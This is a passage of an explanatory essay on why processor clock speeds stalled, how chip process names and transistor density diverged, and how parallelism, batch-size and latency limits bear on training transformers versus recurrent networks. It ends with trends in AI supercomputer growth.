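Wires also make it harder to raise the clock speed. A signal's travel time along a thin wire is roughly proportional to the wire's resistance times its capacitance. When a wire shrinks to 0.7 of its size in every direction, its capacitance falls to 0.7 of its previous value, but its resistance rises to 1.43 times its previous value because the current has a narrower path. Their product is unchanged, so the wire is no faster, while the gates at either end are 43 per cent faster. A wire that still has to cross the whole chip keeps its length but has half the cross-section, so its delay doubles. Designers can add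 amplifiers along the way or let the signal take several clock cycles, but then the parts of the chip have to wait for each other.

### Forecasts of 10 and 29 gigahertz

Few people in the industry expected clock speeds to stop where they did. In December 2000 Intel announced an experimental transistor and said it would lead within five to ten years to processors with more than 400 million transistors, running at 10 GHz on less than one volt. Intel also planned to keep raising the clock speed of its then-new Pentium 4, which had a long pipeline.

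In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, because it used too much power and produced too much heat, and turned to chips with several cores. A few months later Intel also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4. It did not sell a processor with a base speed of 4 GHz until 2014.

The industry's joint forecast was further off. The 2002 update of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which chip makers used to coordinate their plans, projected clock speeds of about 11.5 GHz for 2010 and nearly 29 GHz for 2016. The fastest desktop chip on sale in 2016 peaked at 5 GHz, about a sixth of the projected speed. Ray Kurzweil included the projection in a chart, *Microprocessor Clock Speed*, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The chart's source note lists measured data for 1976 to 1999 and the roadmap's figures for 2001 to 2016, so about a third of the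 trend was a forecast.

These forecasters knew that heat was a problem. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that if designers carried on as they were, chips would within a few years produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. The roadmap relied on engineers finding a way around this, as they had before. Intel's forecast of 400 million transistors, which did not depend on voltage continuing to fall, came true on time.

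## Are chip features still shrinking, and what does the shrinking buy?

Transistors have kept shrinking since clock speeds levelled off, and still are in late 2026, though much more slowly than the names of the manufacturing processes suggest. The added transistors mostly let a chip do more calculations at once. This helps far more in training a transformer than in training an Elman network, which must finish each step before starting the next.

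### What the names measure

In a transistor, current flows along a channel of silicon, and a strip called the gate switches the current on and off. The gate length is how far the current travels under the gate. Engineers also measure the distance from the start of one gate to the start of the next, and do the same for wires. These two distances largely determine how many transistors fit into a square millimetre.

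A chip manufacturing process used to take its name from a real length on the chip. Kogge (2018), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, says that "feature size" once meant the smallest gate length or width and later came to mean the spacing of wires. The table gives approximate dimensions for Intel's processes, mostly from Intel's technical papers.

| Process | Volume production | Gate length | Gate spacing | Finest wire spacing | Memory cell |
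|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 1989 | 1,000 nm | – | – | – |
| 180 nm | 1999 | 130 nm | 480 nm | 500 nm | 5.59 µm² |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 50 nm | 260 nm | 220 nm | 1.00 µm² |
| 32 nm | 2009 | 30 nm | 112 nm | 112 nm | 0.171 µm² |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 20 nm | 70 nm | 52 nm | 0.050 µm² |
| 10 nm | 2019 | 18 nm | 54 nm | 36 nm | 0.031 µm² |
| 18A | 2025 | – | 50 nm | 32 nm | 0.021 µm² |

In the 90-nanometre process the gate was much shorter than the name suggested, but by the 10-nanometre process it was nearly twice as long as the name suggested. The "A" in 18A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so the name suggests 1.8 nanometres, a hundredth of 180. But the gates are only about 10 times closer together than in the 180-nanometre process, and the wires about 16 times. The memory cell's area is 266 times smaller, whereas shrinking every length a hundredfold would have made it 10,000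 times smaller. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7" without shrinking anything.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple, AMD and Nvidia, names its processes the same way. Its N2 process is the "2-nanometre" one, and A16, A14 and A13 are supposed to follow. If the names were lengths, halving the length would fit four times as many transistors into each square millimetre.

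| Step | Density gain if the names were lengths | Density gain TSMC promises |
|---|---|---|
| N2 to A16 | 1.56× | up to about 1.1× |
| N2 to A14 | 2.04× | a little over 1.2× |
| A14 to A13 | 1.16× | 1.06× |

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* describes A16 as essentially an improved N2 with its power wiring moved to the back of the chip, so A16 has the largest mismatch for its size.

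Transistor density has still risen over 40,000-fold since the 1980s, by a rough comparison. Intel's 80486 had 1.2 million transistors on about 165 square millimetres, or roughly 7,000 per square millimetre. The analysis firm TechInsights estimated that the densest logic in N2 has 313 million transistors per square millimetre. The comparison overstates the gain somewhat, because the 80486 figure is an average over the whole chip and the N2 figure is not.

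Some of the recent gain came from rearranging transistors. Chip designers build logic from standard blocks, which sit in rows. When Intel moved from its previous process, Intel 3, to 18A, it kept its gates 50 nanometres apart and widened the spacing of its finest wires from 30 nanometres to 32. But it cut the height of its taller blocks from 240 nanometres to 180, so a third more of them fit into the same area.

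### What is in production

TSMC has mass-produced N2 chips since the last quarter of 2025. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five factories were due to start increasing N2 production in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, N2 brought in 8 per cent of TSMC's revenue from wafers (the silicon discs on which it makes chips), up from 3 per cent a quarter earlier, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

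A16 has slipped slightly. TSMC's Kevin Zhang told Tom's Hardware that it would be ready in 2026 but that volume production would probably begin in 2027, depending on customers. Chief executive C.C. Wei said in October that TSMC would start trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC (2026) plans to follow it in 2029 with A13 and A12, the latter a version of A14 with power wiring on the back of the chip.

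Intel began volume production on 18A in the second half of 2025. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November 2026 that the yield, or the share of chips that work, had reached 70 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* calls this about normal for a new process, but notes that Tan did not say whether he was counting every working chip or only those good enough to sell. Tan also announced the first outside customer for the process without naming it. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) suggests it may be Microsoft, which had reportedly signed up a year earlier. Intel has committed to mass production on its next process, 14A, in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*).

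The evidence on Samsung comes mainly from press reports. Unnamed industry sources cited by 鲍 in *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* say the yield of Samsung's first 2-nanometre process, SF2, has risen from about 30 per cent in mid-2025 to nearly 60 per cent. Samsung is already mass-producing a phone chip with a second version, SF2P, according to Báo Mới's *Samsung sản xuất hàng loạt chip 2nm Exynos 2700*. 조 (2026) reports in *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다* that Samsung aims to start making 1.4-nanometre chips in 2029.

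### Forecasts of the gate length

The industry's joint roadmap, which had projected a 29 GHz clock by 2016, was also too optimistic about how soon gates would shrink. Gropp's *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling* compares the editions of 2005, 2008, 2011 and 2013. Between editions, the projected date for a given gate length slipped first by three years and then by five.

Gropp sets his students an exercise in which density doubles every two years through shrinking transistors alone. Their length would have to fall by 16 per cent a year, from 18.4 nanometres in 2014 to 2.7 in 2025. The 2013 roadmap projected 6.75 nanometres for 2025, and the 2022 edition of its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), gave 14.

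The density forecast was much more accurate. Kogge reproduces the 2013 edition's forecast of 204 million transistors per square millimetre for microprocessors in 2024. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone chip released in 2023, has 19 billion transistors on about 104 square millimetres, or 183 million per square millimetre. Manufacturers had nearly reached the predicted density with gates about twice the predicted length. By the 2013 edition, the roadmap's clock speed forecasts had also become realistic. The forecast for 2024 was 6.2 GHz, the same as the peak speed of Intel's fastest chip that year.

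The IRDS expects little further shrinking:

| Year | Gate length | Gate spacing | Finest wire spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 nm | 48 nm | 24 nm |
| 2025 | 14 nm | 45 nm | 20 nm |
| 2028 | 12 nm | 42 nm | 16 nm |
| 2031 | 12 nm | 40 nm | 16 nm |
| 2034 | 12 nm | 38 nm | 16 nm |

After 2028, the IRDS forecast relies mainly on stacking layers of transistors. Even this forecast may be too optimistic about spacing, because Intel's 18A process, which went into production in 2025, has wider spacing than the IRDS predicted for 2022.

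### New ways to pack transistors in

A transistor with a short gate is hard to switch off because the ends of its channel are so close together that the voltage between them also starts to control the current. Engineers used to strengthen the gate's control by thinning the insulation beneath it, but Kogge notes that electrons began to leak through once this layer was about four atoms thick.

Chipmakers instead changed the transistor's shape. In 2011 Intel announced a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin, with the gate covering three sides. N2, 18A and SF2 use a stack of thin horizontal sheets, with the gate covering all four sides of each sheet. The added gate coverage makes leakage easier to control, and several stacked sheets can carry more current than one channel in the same area.

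Moving the thick power wires to the back of the chip frees space on the front for the fine wires that carry signals. It also shortens the power's route, so less voltage is lost. Intel already does this in 18A. Allcom's *TSMC’s 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*, a copy of an AnandTech article, explains that TSMC's version connects directly to each transistor, which saves the most space but is the most complex and expensive to make. According to 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍*, Wei said in October that some AI chips might use it while phones such as the iPhone do not.

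Closer wires also need finer printing. Manufacturers project the pattern for each layer onto the wafer with light, and the smallest line they can print is roughly

line width = k × wavelength / aperture

The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the rest of the process. Today's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With k at 0.32, machines with an aperture of 0.33 print lines about 13 nanometres wide, and the newer "High-NA" machines, with an aperture of 0.55, print lines about 8 nanometres wide. But a High-NA machine exposes only half as much area at a time and reportedly costs nearly twice as much as the older kind.

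Intel has bought High-NA machines and plans to use them for 14A. TSMC will wait until 2030, and Wei argued on the October call that the machines would be mature and affordable enough by then. TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that A13 and A12 will not use them. With the older machines, a manufacturer can print very fine patterns in several passes, which takes more time and allows more errors.

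Stacked transistors are further off. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, which normally sit side by side. Putting one type on top of the other could at best nearly halve the area, though the extra wiring would take up some of the space saved. Intel, TSMC and Samsung have shown working test devices at conferences, but none sells chips that use this design.

Manufacturers can also put more silicon into each package without shrinking anything. TSMC plans to produce packages in 2028 that hold about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory. This adds transistors, but it doesn't make each one cheaper or reduce the power it uses.

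### What has slowed

Memory cells are shrinking more slowly than they used to, as the table of Intel's dimensions shows. A cell stores one bit in the chip's cache and usually consists of six transistors. Intel's cell became 33 times smaller between 1999 and 2009, 5.5 times smaller over the next ten years, and only 1.5 times smaller between 2019 and 2025. TSMC's cell was the same size, 0.021 square micrometres, in its 5-nanometre process of 2020 and its main 3-nanometre process of 2023. TSMC's N2 process reportedly reduces it to about 0.0175.

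Memory cells are hard to shrink partly because their six transistors have to be well matched. Random differences between the transistors matter more as they get smaller, and differences that are too large may make the cell lose its bit at low voltage. The cell's layout was also already tight, so the rearrangements that made logic denser help it less. Some manufacturers now put part of the cache on a separate chip. AMD, for example, has attached cache chips made with a 7-nanometre process to 5-nanometre processors, since a newer process would have made the cache only slightly smaller.

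Speed gains are modest too. Here are the manufacturers' own or reported figures for some new processes. Each process can provide the full speed gain, the full power saving, or part of each.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | 3 nm | up to 15% more | up to 30% less |
| TSMC N2U | N2P | 3–4% more | 8–10% less |
| TSMC A16 | 2 nm | up to 10% more | up to 20% less |
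| TSMC A14 | N2 | 10–15% more | up to 30% less |
| Samsung SF2P | SF2 | 12% more | 25% less |

A14 should arrive about three years after N2, so a 15 per cent gain comes to less than 5 per cent a year. If density rose by 20 per cent every three years, it would take more than 11 years to double. TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026) quotes Wei as saying that developing a new generation and bringing it to high volume now takes five to seven years, and that there are no shortcuts.

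Transistors may no longer be getting cheaper, either. 鲍 gives a price of about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer from TSMC and $20,000 for a 3-nanometre one. TSMC said that N2 would fit about 15 per cent more transistors into the same area, so if the yields are equal, the price per transistor rises by a factor of

1.5 / 1.15 ≈ 1.3

In a 2023 conference talk, Milind Shah of Google showed estimates that the cost per gate had stopped falling after the 28-nanometre generation, more than ten years earlier.

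Wafer prices include the chipmaker's profit as well as its costs, however. TSMC has more than 70 per cent of the contract chipmaking market, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times what it spent on production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Stronger competition might bring wafer prices down. Costs also fall as a process matures. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) describes such a reduction, although Intel's manufacturing business was still losing money.

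### Where the added transistors go

Designers used the extra transistors partly to make each core more complex. When a manufacturer halves every length, the same design should take up a quarter of the area. Kogge found that real cores shrank only to about 63 per cent of their earlier area, because designers kept adding features, such as units that perform the same operation on several numbers at once.

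Caches took many more transistors. A 36-megabyte cache, the size in Intel's 2024 desktop chip, has about 300 million memory cells. Those cells alone would have covered nearly 1,700 square millimetres in the 180-nanometre process, far more than a whole processor. They would cover about 6 square millimetres in the 18A process.

The rest went mostly into more cores and arithmetic units. One Intel server processor built with 18A has up to 288 cores. Nvidia's H100, made with a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, has 80 billion transistors and can do about 540,000 16-bit operations in each clock cycle, provided they are independent of one another.

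Heat prevents designers from running a whole chip at full speed. With voltage and clock speed fixed, each doubling of the gates in a given area makes the chip hotter. After five doublings, only about 18 per cent of the gates could switch at the original rate without producing more heat than before. In 2011 Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues forecast that by the 8-nanometre generation more than half of a chip would have to stay switched off, which they called "dark silicon".

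Few chips leave half their area unused. Cache suits the problem because most of its cells are idle in any given cycle. Phone chips have separate circuits for video, photographs and neural networks that switch on only when needed. Server chips run many cores at lower speeds.

With TSMC's A14 process, designers have to choose between saving power and gaining speed. By TSMC's figures, if they take the full 30 per cent power saving and fit 20 per cent more transistors into each square millimetre, the heat from that area falls to 84 per cent of what it was (1.2 × 0.7). If they take the extra speed instead, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat rises by 20 per cent.

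### Is Moore's law dead?

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted about 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. Gropp defines the original version of Moore's law in terms of the number of transistors per chip at constant cost, although many people think the law is about speed. Gropp says the original version has not held for years.

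Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared Moore's law dead in September 2022, when customers complained about the prices of the company's new graphics cards. He said that wafers had become much more expensive and that chip prices would no longer fall. This explanation suited Nvidia because it was raising its prices. It also suited Nvidia to say that progress would now have to come from chip design and software, because it sells both.

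A few days later Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said that Moore's law was "alive and well". He expected a trillion transistors in one package by 2030. Intel was then spending heavily on factories and trying to persuade other companies to have their chips made there. In late 2023 he conceded that the doubling now took closer to three years.

TSMC, which profits from every move to a newer process, argued in a 2019 article that Moore's law was not dead, because density was still rising. In 2024, Zhang said he didn't care whether the law was alive or dead as long as TSMC could keep improving its technology.

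Huang and Gelsinger were partly talking about different things. Huang has the better case on cost, at least at current wafer prices. Gelsinger was counting transistors per package, and that number is still rising quickly. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors and its Rubin processor of 2026 has 336 billion, a doubling about every two years. But Rubin uses two large chips and the H100 uses one, so the number on each chip has only about doubled in four years.

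## Can many processors do the work of one faster processor?

Smaller transistors now give buyers more processors rather than much faster ones. Whether this helps a 1980s algorithm depends on how much of its work the processors can share. Sharing the work matters mainly during training, because a trained transformer or Elman network can reply fast enough for conversation.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the classic case against relying on many processors in a 1967 conference paper, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. He estimated that about 40 per cent of the instructions programs ran were housekeeping, such as managing data, and that processors probably could not share this work. Even if programmers halved the housekeeping, it would still take a fifth of the original time, so adding processors could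 make the program at most five times faster.

Amdahl gave no formula, but engineers now write his argument as

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the job that can be split among processors, and N is the number of processors. Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are spent on work that can't be split. Ten processors finish in 14.5 hours, a hundred in just under 6 and a thousand in about 5.1. Adding more processors can never bring the time below 5 hours, so the speedup never exceeds 20. A single processor a hundred times faster would finish in one hour.

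In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported results that seemed to contradict this. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three physics simulations on 1,024 processors. The serial share was 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, for which the formula predicts speedups of about 110 to 200, but they measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

The difference arose because the Sandia team had made the simulations larger to suit the machine. A finer simulation has more points to calculate in parallel, while the serial work, such as loading the program, stays about the same. If 1,000 processors spend 5 per cent of their time on serial work and 95 per cent on parallel work, one processor would need

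0.05 + 0.95 × 1,000 ≈ 950

times as long for the same job. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that the two laws are identical. In this example, the serial work would be only about 0.005 per cent of the job on a single processor, and with that figure Amdahl's formula also gives 950. Amdahl's version suits someone who wants the same job done sooner, and Gustafson's suits someone who wants a larger job done in the same time. Companies that train language models mostly want the larger job.

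### How large a batch can be

During training, a transformer processes all the positions of a text at once. Developers also group many texts into a batch, divide it among the chips, average the gradients that the chips calculate, and then update the weights. The layers and the updates must still run in order, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, and each update starts from the weights that the last one produced.

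Larger batches mean fewer updates for the same amount of text. This works well as long as the gradient is noisy, because averaging over more text makes it more accurate, much as a pollster gets a better estimate by asking more people. Beyond some point the gradient is accurate enough, and more text in the batch adds little. Researchers call this point the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give an approximate formula from earlier work by Sam McCandlish and colleagues:

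improvement per update = largest possible improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

An update using a batch a tenth of the critical size achieves 9 per cent of the largest possible improvement. This rises to 50 per cent at the critical size and 91 per cent at ten times the critical size. The first tenfold increase in batch size makes each update 5.5 times as useful, but the second makes it only 1.8 times as useful.

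In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly. They took copies of two language models, with one billion and seven billion weights, saved at different stages of training. They trained each copy on another two billion tokens with various batch sizes to find the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and enlarging them later, they trained a model to a slightly lower loss with 43 per cent fewer updates.

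Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the critical size depends mainly on the amount of training text and much less on the size of the network. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fitted rule, in which D is the number of training tokens:

critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × D^0.47

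For Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives a batch of about 36 million tokens, or 430,000 updates in a row. With batches of 17 million tokens, Llama would need about 930,000. Both figures are extrapolations from much smaller training runs.

### The limit set by delay

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how fast those updates could follow one another if the developer had unlimited chips. They found that even a tiny matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, takes an Nvidia A100 chip about 4.5 microseconds. Sending results between chips also takes microseconds, so they allowed 9 microseconds for each step. In their simplified model, every layer needs two steps on the way forward and two on the way back.

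Llama has 126 layers, so each update would take at least 4.5 milliseconds. At that rate, 430,000 updates take 33 minutes and 930,000 take 70 minutes. Meta's actual run took many weeks, even with about 16,000 chips, because the chips had so much arithmetic to do. In principle, many more processors could have made the run hundreds of times shorter without a higher clock speed.

The same calculation shows how large a training run could become before delay made it impossible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a limit of three months, batches of four million tokens and a network of 100 layers:

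1. Each update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow about 2.2 billion updates.
2. Those updates cover about 8.7 × 10^15 tokens.
3. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a network of about 430 trillion weights.
4. At six operations per weight per token, training takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

That is about 500,000 times Llama's training compute. Efficiency would fall much sooner, because above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 500 times Llama's compute, H100 chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data.

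The limit of 2 × 10^31 FLOP depends heavily on the assumptions. Doubling the batch size doubles both the amount of text and the size of the network that fit into three months, so it quadruples the limit. If developers could use the batch size of 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured, and nothing else changed, the limit would rise about 18-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that chips would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP under a much more optimistic assumption about how batches grow with the size of the run. But cost is likely to limit runs first, since they calculate that even a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

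Faster hardware would help less than better training methods. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that engineers could cut the delays by at most a factor of ten without a major change in technology, which would raise the limit a hundredfold. According to the course notes *Dennard scaling*, network switches contain processors too, so the stall in clock speeds also keeps the delay between chips from falling.

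### What delay does to a recurrent network

The same 9 microseconds per step can be used to roughly estimate the minimum training time for a large Elman network. If it trains on passages of 8,000 tokens, each update takes 8,000 steps forward and 8,000 back, or at least 0.14 seconds, which is 32 times Llama's minimum. With 430,000 to 930,000 updates, training would take at least 17 to 37 hours. Nobody has established that recurrent networks work well with such large batches. If they do, their serial steps would not prevent a run of Llama's size, though the developer would still need enough chips to do the arithmetic.

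These estimates assume that the old network is trained in a modern way. Elman's own network processed a single stream of words. A faithful copy processing Llama's training text the same way would have to take 15.6 trillion steps one after another. At 9 microseconds each, the forward steps alone would take four and a half years, and additional processors could not shorten this. Under the whole-package reading, therefore, the old network needs faster serial hardware unless splitting the text into many streams is allowed, which is a small change to the program that anyone could have made in 1989.

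### Replying at the speed of speech

Every design covered so far generates text serially, because the network has to produce one token before it can compute the next. People speak at about two to three words, or three to four tokens, a second.

By a rough calculation, current chips can produce text much faster than people speak. To produce one token, the chips running Llama must read all 810 gigabytes of its weights from memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a figure of 3.35 terabytes a second for how fast an H100 can read memory, so sixteen H100s need about 15 milliseconds. That allows 66 tokens a second, or about 50 words, which is roughly 20 times the speed of speech. Commercial chatbots generally produce tens to hundreds of tokens a second.

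Adding chips reduces the time spent reading weights but not the delay between layers. With 126 layers and two 9-microsecond steps in each, a token takes at least 2.3 milliseconds, so the rate levels off at about 440 tokens a second. Chips designed for low delay can be faster, but 440 tokens a second is ample for a Turing test, since Jones and Bergen had to slow their programs down.

Once trained, an Elman network has no disadvantage here. Danieli and colleagues mention that recurrent networks then need less memory and run more efficiently than transformers.

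Serial speed matters more for models that write out their reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning delays its reply by two and a half minutes at 66 tokens a second, or by 23 seconds at 440. In a five-minute Turing test, either delay could make a judge suspicious.

A model seems to do better by writing one long chain of reasoning than by having several copies each write a shorter chain at the same time and vote on the answer. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck in which longer chains consistently beat majority voting on four sets of mathematics problems, using the same total number of tokens. On a test of graduate-level science questions, another team found that voting stopped helping while longer reasoning continued to improve the answers.

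### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The transformer is easy to run in parallel because it puts every text through the same number of layers, regardless of length. This also limits what it can work out in one pass. For example, it might be given a list of a thousand instructions, such as "set B to the opposite of A" and "switch C on if A and B are both on", and asked whether the last item is on. The obvious method takes a thousand steps in order, but Llama has only 126 layers. It would need a shortcut, and most complexity theorists believe that no shortcut works for all such lists.

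*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turned this intuition into a theorem. It proved that if a transformer's numbers have limited precision, then anything it can do in one pass can also be done by a circuit with a fixed number of layers of simple gates. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and the number of gates grows only moderately with the length of the input. If a widely held conjecture is true, it follows that no such transformer can, in one pass, solve every set of linear equations exactly or decide for every grammar whether a given string follows it. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to transformers whose numbers are far more precise than those in real networks.

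Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as easy to run in parallel as a transformer will have similar limits. They also note that their theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so it does not rule out a real transformer solving shorter problems. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can count symbols, so the theorem also does not explain why the transformer in the experiments could not determine whether a symbol appeared an odd or even number of times. That transformer probably failed to learn a method that its design allowed.

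A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. If it writes down whether each item on the list is on, it can use its earlier answers to take the next step. Each new token sends the calculation through all 126 layers again, so a thousand tokens provide 126,000 layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theorem does not cover this case. An Elman network gets another step with every token it reads, even if it writes nothing.

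Liu and colleagues conclude that progress on many important problems, including mathematical reasoning and planning, requires more serial computation, which parallel computation cannot replace. They cite an experiment in which networks learned to control a simulated humanoid body. A network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096. They recommend that hardware designers work on faster processors with shorter delays as well as on more parallel ones.

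The argument is more convincing for long calculations than for everyday ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that even grade-school mathematics is probably serial in their sense, but problems at that level usually take only a few steps, well within the depth of a large transformer. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory concerns the hardest cases, and that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice or give a good enough approximation.

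Ordinary conversation seems to need little computation that has to be done in sequence. Llama and GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute test without any hidden reasoning, and most judges made small talk. A judge could expose a program's trouble with long sequences of steps by asking it to follow a long list of instructions, though many people would also fail without pencil and paper.

### The hardware lottery

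Recurrent networks may have lost to transformers partly because the available chips suited transformers better. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe a research idea winning because it fits the available hardware and software, though it may not be the best one.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Most of the methods behind deep networks existed by 1989, but the processors of the time were badly suited to them. Those processors handled instructions one at a time and had a single narrow connection to memory, while neural networks need huge numbers of similar multiplications. Graphics chips, designed for video games and films, happened to be good at this. She mentions a 2012 project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics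 chips.

This history supports the view that 1980s researchers lacked suitable machines. The later chips did far more work in parallel, often at lower clock speeds than ordinary processors, so "faster" is too simple a description of what the researchers lacked.

For recurrent networks, the evidence is mixed. Danieli and colleagues say parallel training was a key reason researchers adopted transformers so quickly. When they found a way to train simplified LSTMs in parallel, the largest ones predicted text about as well as transformers, as one would expect from Hooker's theory. That theory may also help explain why researchers put so little effort into scaling up LSTMs.

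But transformers also had advantages that did not depend on the chip. Gundlach and colleagues compared models by counting operations, which ignores how quickly a chip carries them out, and the LSTM still fell behind. A faster serial processor would also not have made the plain recurrent layer that Mishra and colleagues tested any better at finding facts in a text, because the layer would have given the same answers sooner.

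Recurrent networks also did not produce convincing conversation before 2004, while serial speed was still rising quickly. This is only weak evidence against the lottery explanation, because the machines were far too slow and the networks had too little text to learn from. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. If processors had kept getting faster instead of more numerous, transformers would have lost much of their advantage in training time, but they would still have been better at retrieving details from a text.

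## How long can total computing speed keep rising?

Linking chips together has made total computing speed rise far faster than the speed of any one processor. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 machines and found that the leading ones got 2.5 times faster every year between 2019 and 2025. Most of this gain came from higher spending and electricity use, which cannot keep doubling every year for long. Better chips alone would raise speed by perhaps 30 per cent a year.

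### Four sources of growth

The computation that goes into the largest training runs has grown even faster than the machines, because the runs have also got longer. Four rates multiply together:

| Source | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed of each chip, in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.6× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Switching to lower-precision arithmetic | about 1.1× |
| Length of the training run | 1.4× |

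The product is about 4, close to the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Pilz and colleagues cite for the largest training runs. Epoch AI now estimates yearly growth of about 5-fold for language models since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6.

The first figure overstates progress in chip design. Leading machines use the newest chips, while AI chips in general get about 1.38 times faster each year at 16-bit arithmetic. Newer chips also use more electricity. The leading machines' power use doubled every year while their number of chips grew 1.6-fold, so power per chip grew about 1.25-fold. That leaves a gain of about 1.3-fold a year in computing speed per watt. Pilz and colleagues directly estimate this gain at 1.34-fold, and Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, puts it at 1.4-fold.

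Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory each number needs and roughly doubles the speed of the arithmetic. The 1.1 in the table comes from dividing two growth rates that Pilz and colleagues report for company-owned machines. Their speed grew 3.0-fold a year when each machine was measured at its fastest precision, and 2.7-fold a year in 16-bit arithmetic. The gains from lower precision will run out, because four halvings reduce a 16-bit number to a single bit, and networks may stop learning well before that.

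Growth in the length of training runs will end even sooner. If length keeps growing 1.4 times a year, the largest runs in 2030 would last about 16 months. A developer planning such a run might do better to wait, buy faster chips and finish on the same date.

### How much of the growth is bought

The hardware cost of the leading machines grew 1.9-fold a year, so the computing speed that a dollar buys grew by only 2.5/1.9, or about 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for

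ln 1.9 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.70

or 70 per cent of the growth in speed. If budgets had stayed level, speed would have doubled about every two and a half years, and a tenfold gain would have taken more than eight years. With rising budgets, a tenfold gain took two and a half.

Comparing machines from the start and end of the period shows this even more strongly. Summit, the leading machine in 2019, belonged to an American government laboratory, cost about $200 million and used 13 megawatts. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI was running in March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion and used about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, but cost 35 times as much and used 23 times as much power. The comparison probably overstates the rise in cost a little, because governments often get discounts on hardware.

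Growth did not slow in the following year. Epoch AI measures sites by how many Nvidia H100 chips would do the same work, and found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 760,000 at a Meta site in May 2026. Pilz and colleagues had projected 500,000 for June 2026 by extending their trend.

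According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing speed that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and power that doubles every ten months grows 2.3-fold. About 70 per cent of the recent growth in computing speed, again measured in logarithms, therefore came with more electricity.

The sites companies are now building suggest a somewhat slower pace. Based on its mid-2026 list of sites, Epoch AI expected the record to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, 2.0 million in October 2027 and 3.7 million in January 2028. At that rate, the record doubles about every ten months. Companies may still announce or enlarge other sites, but they would have to start building soon to open one by 2028.

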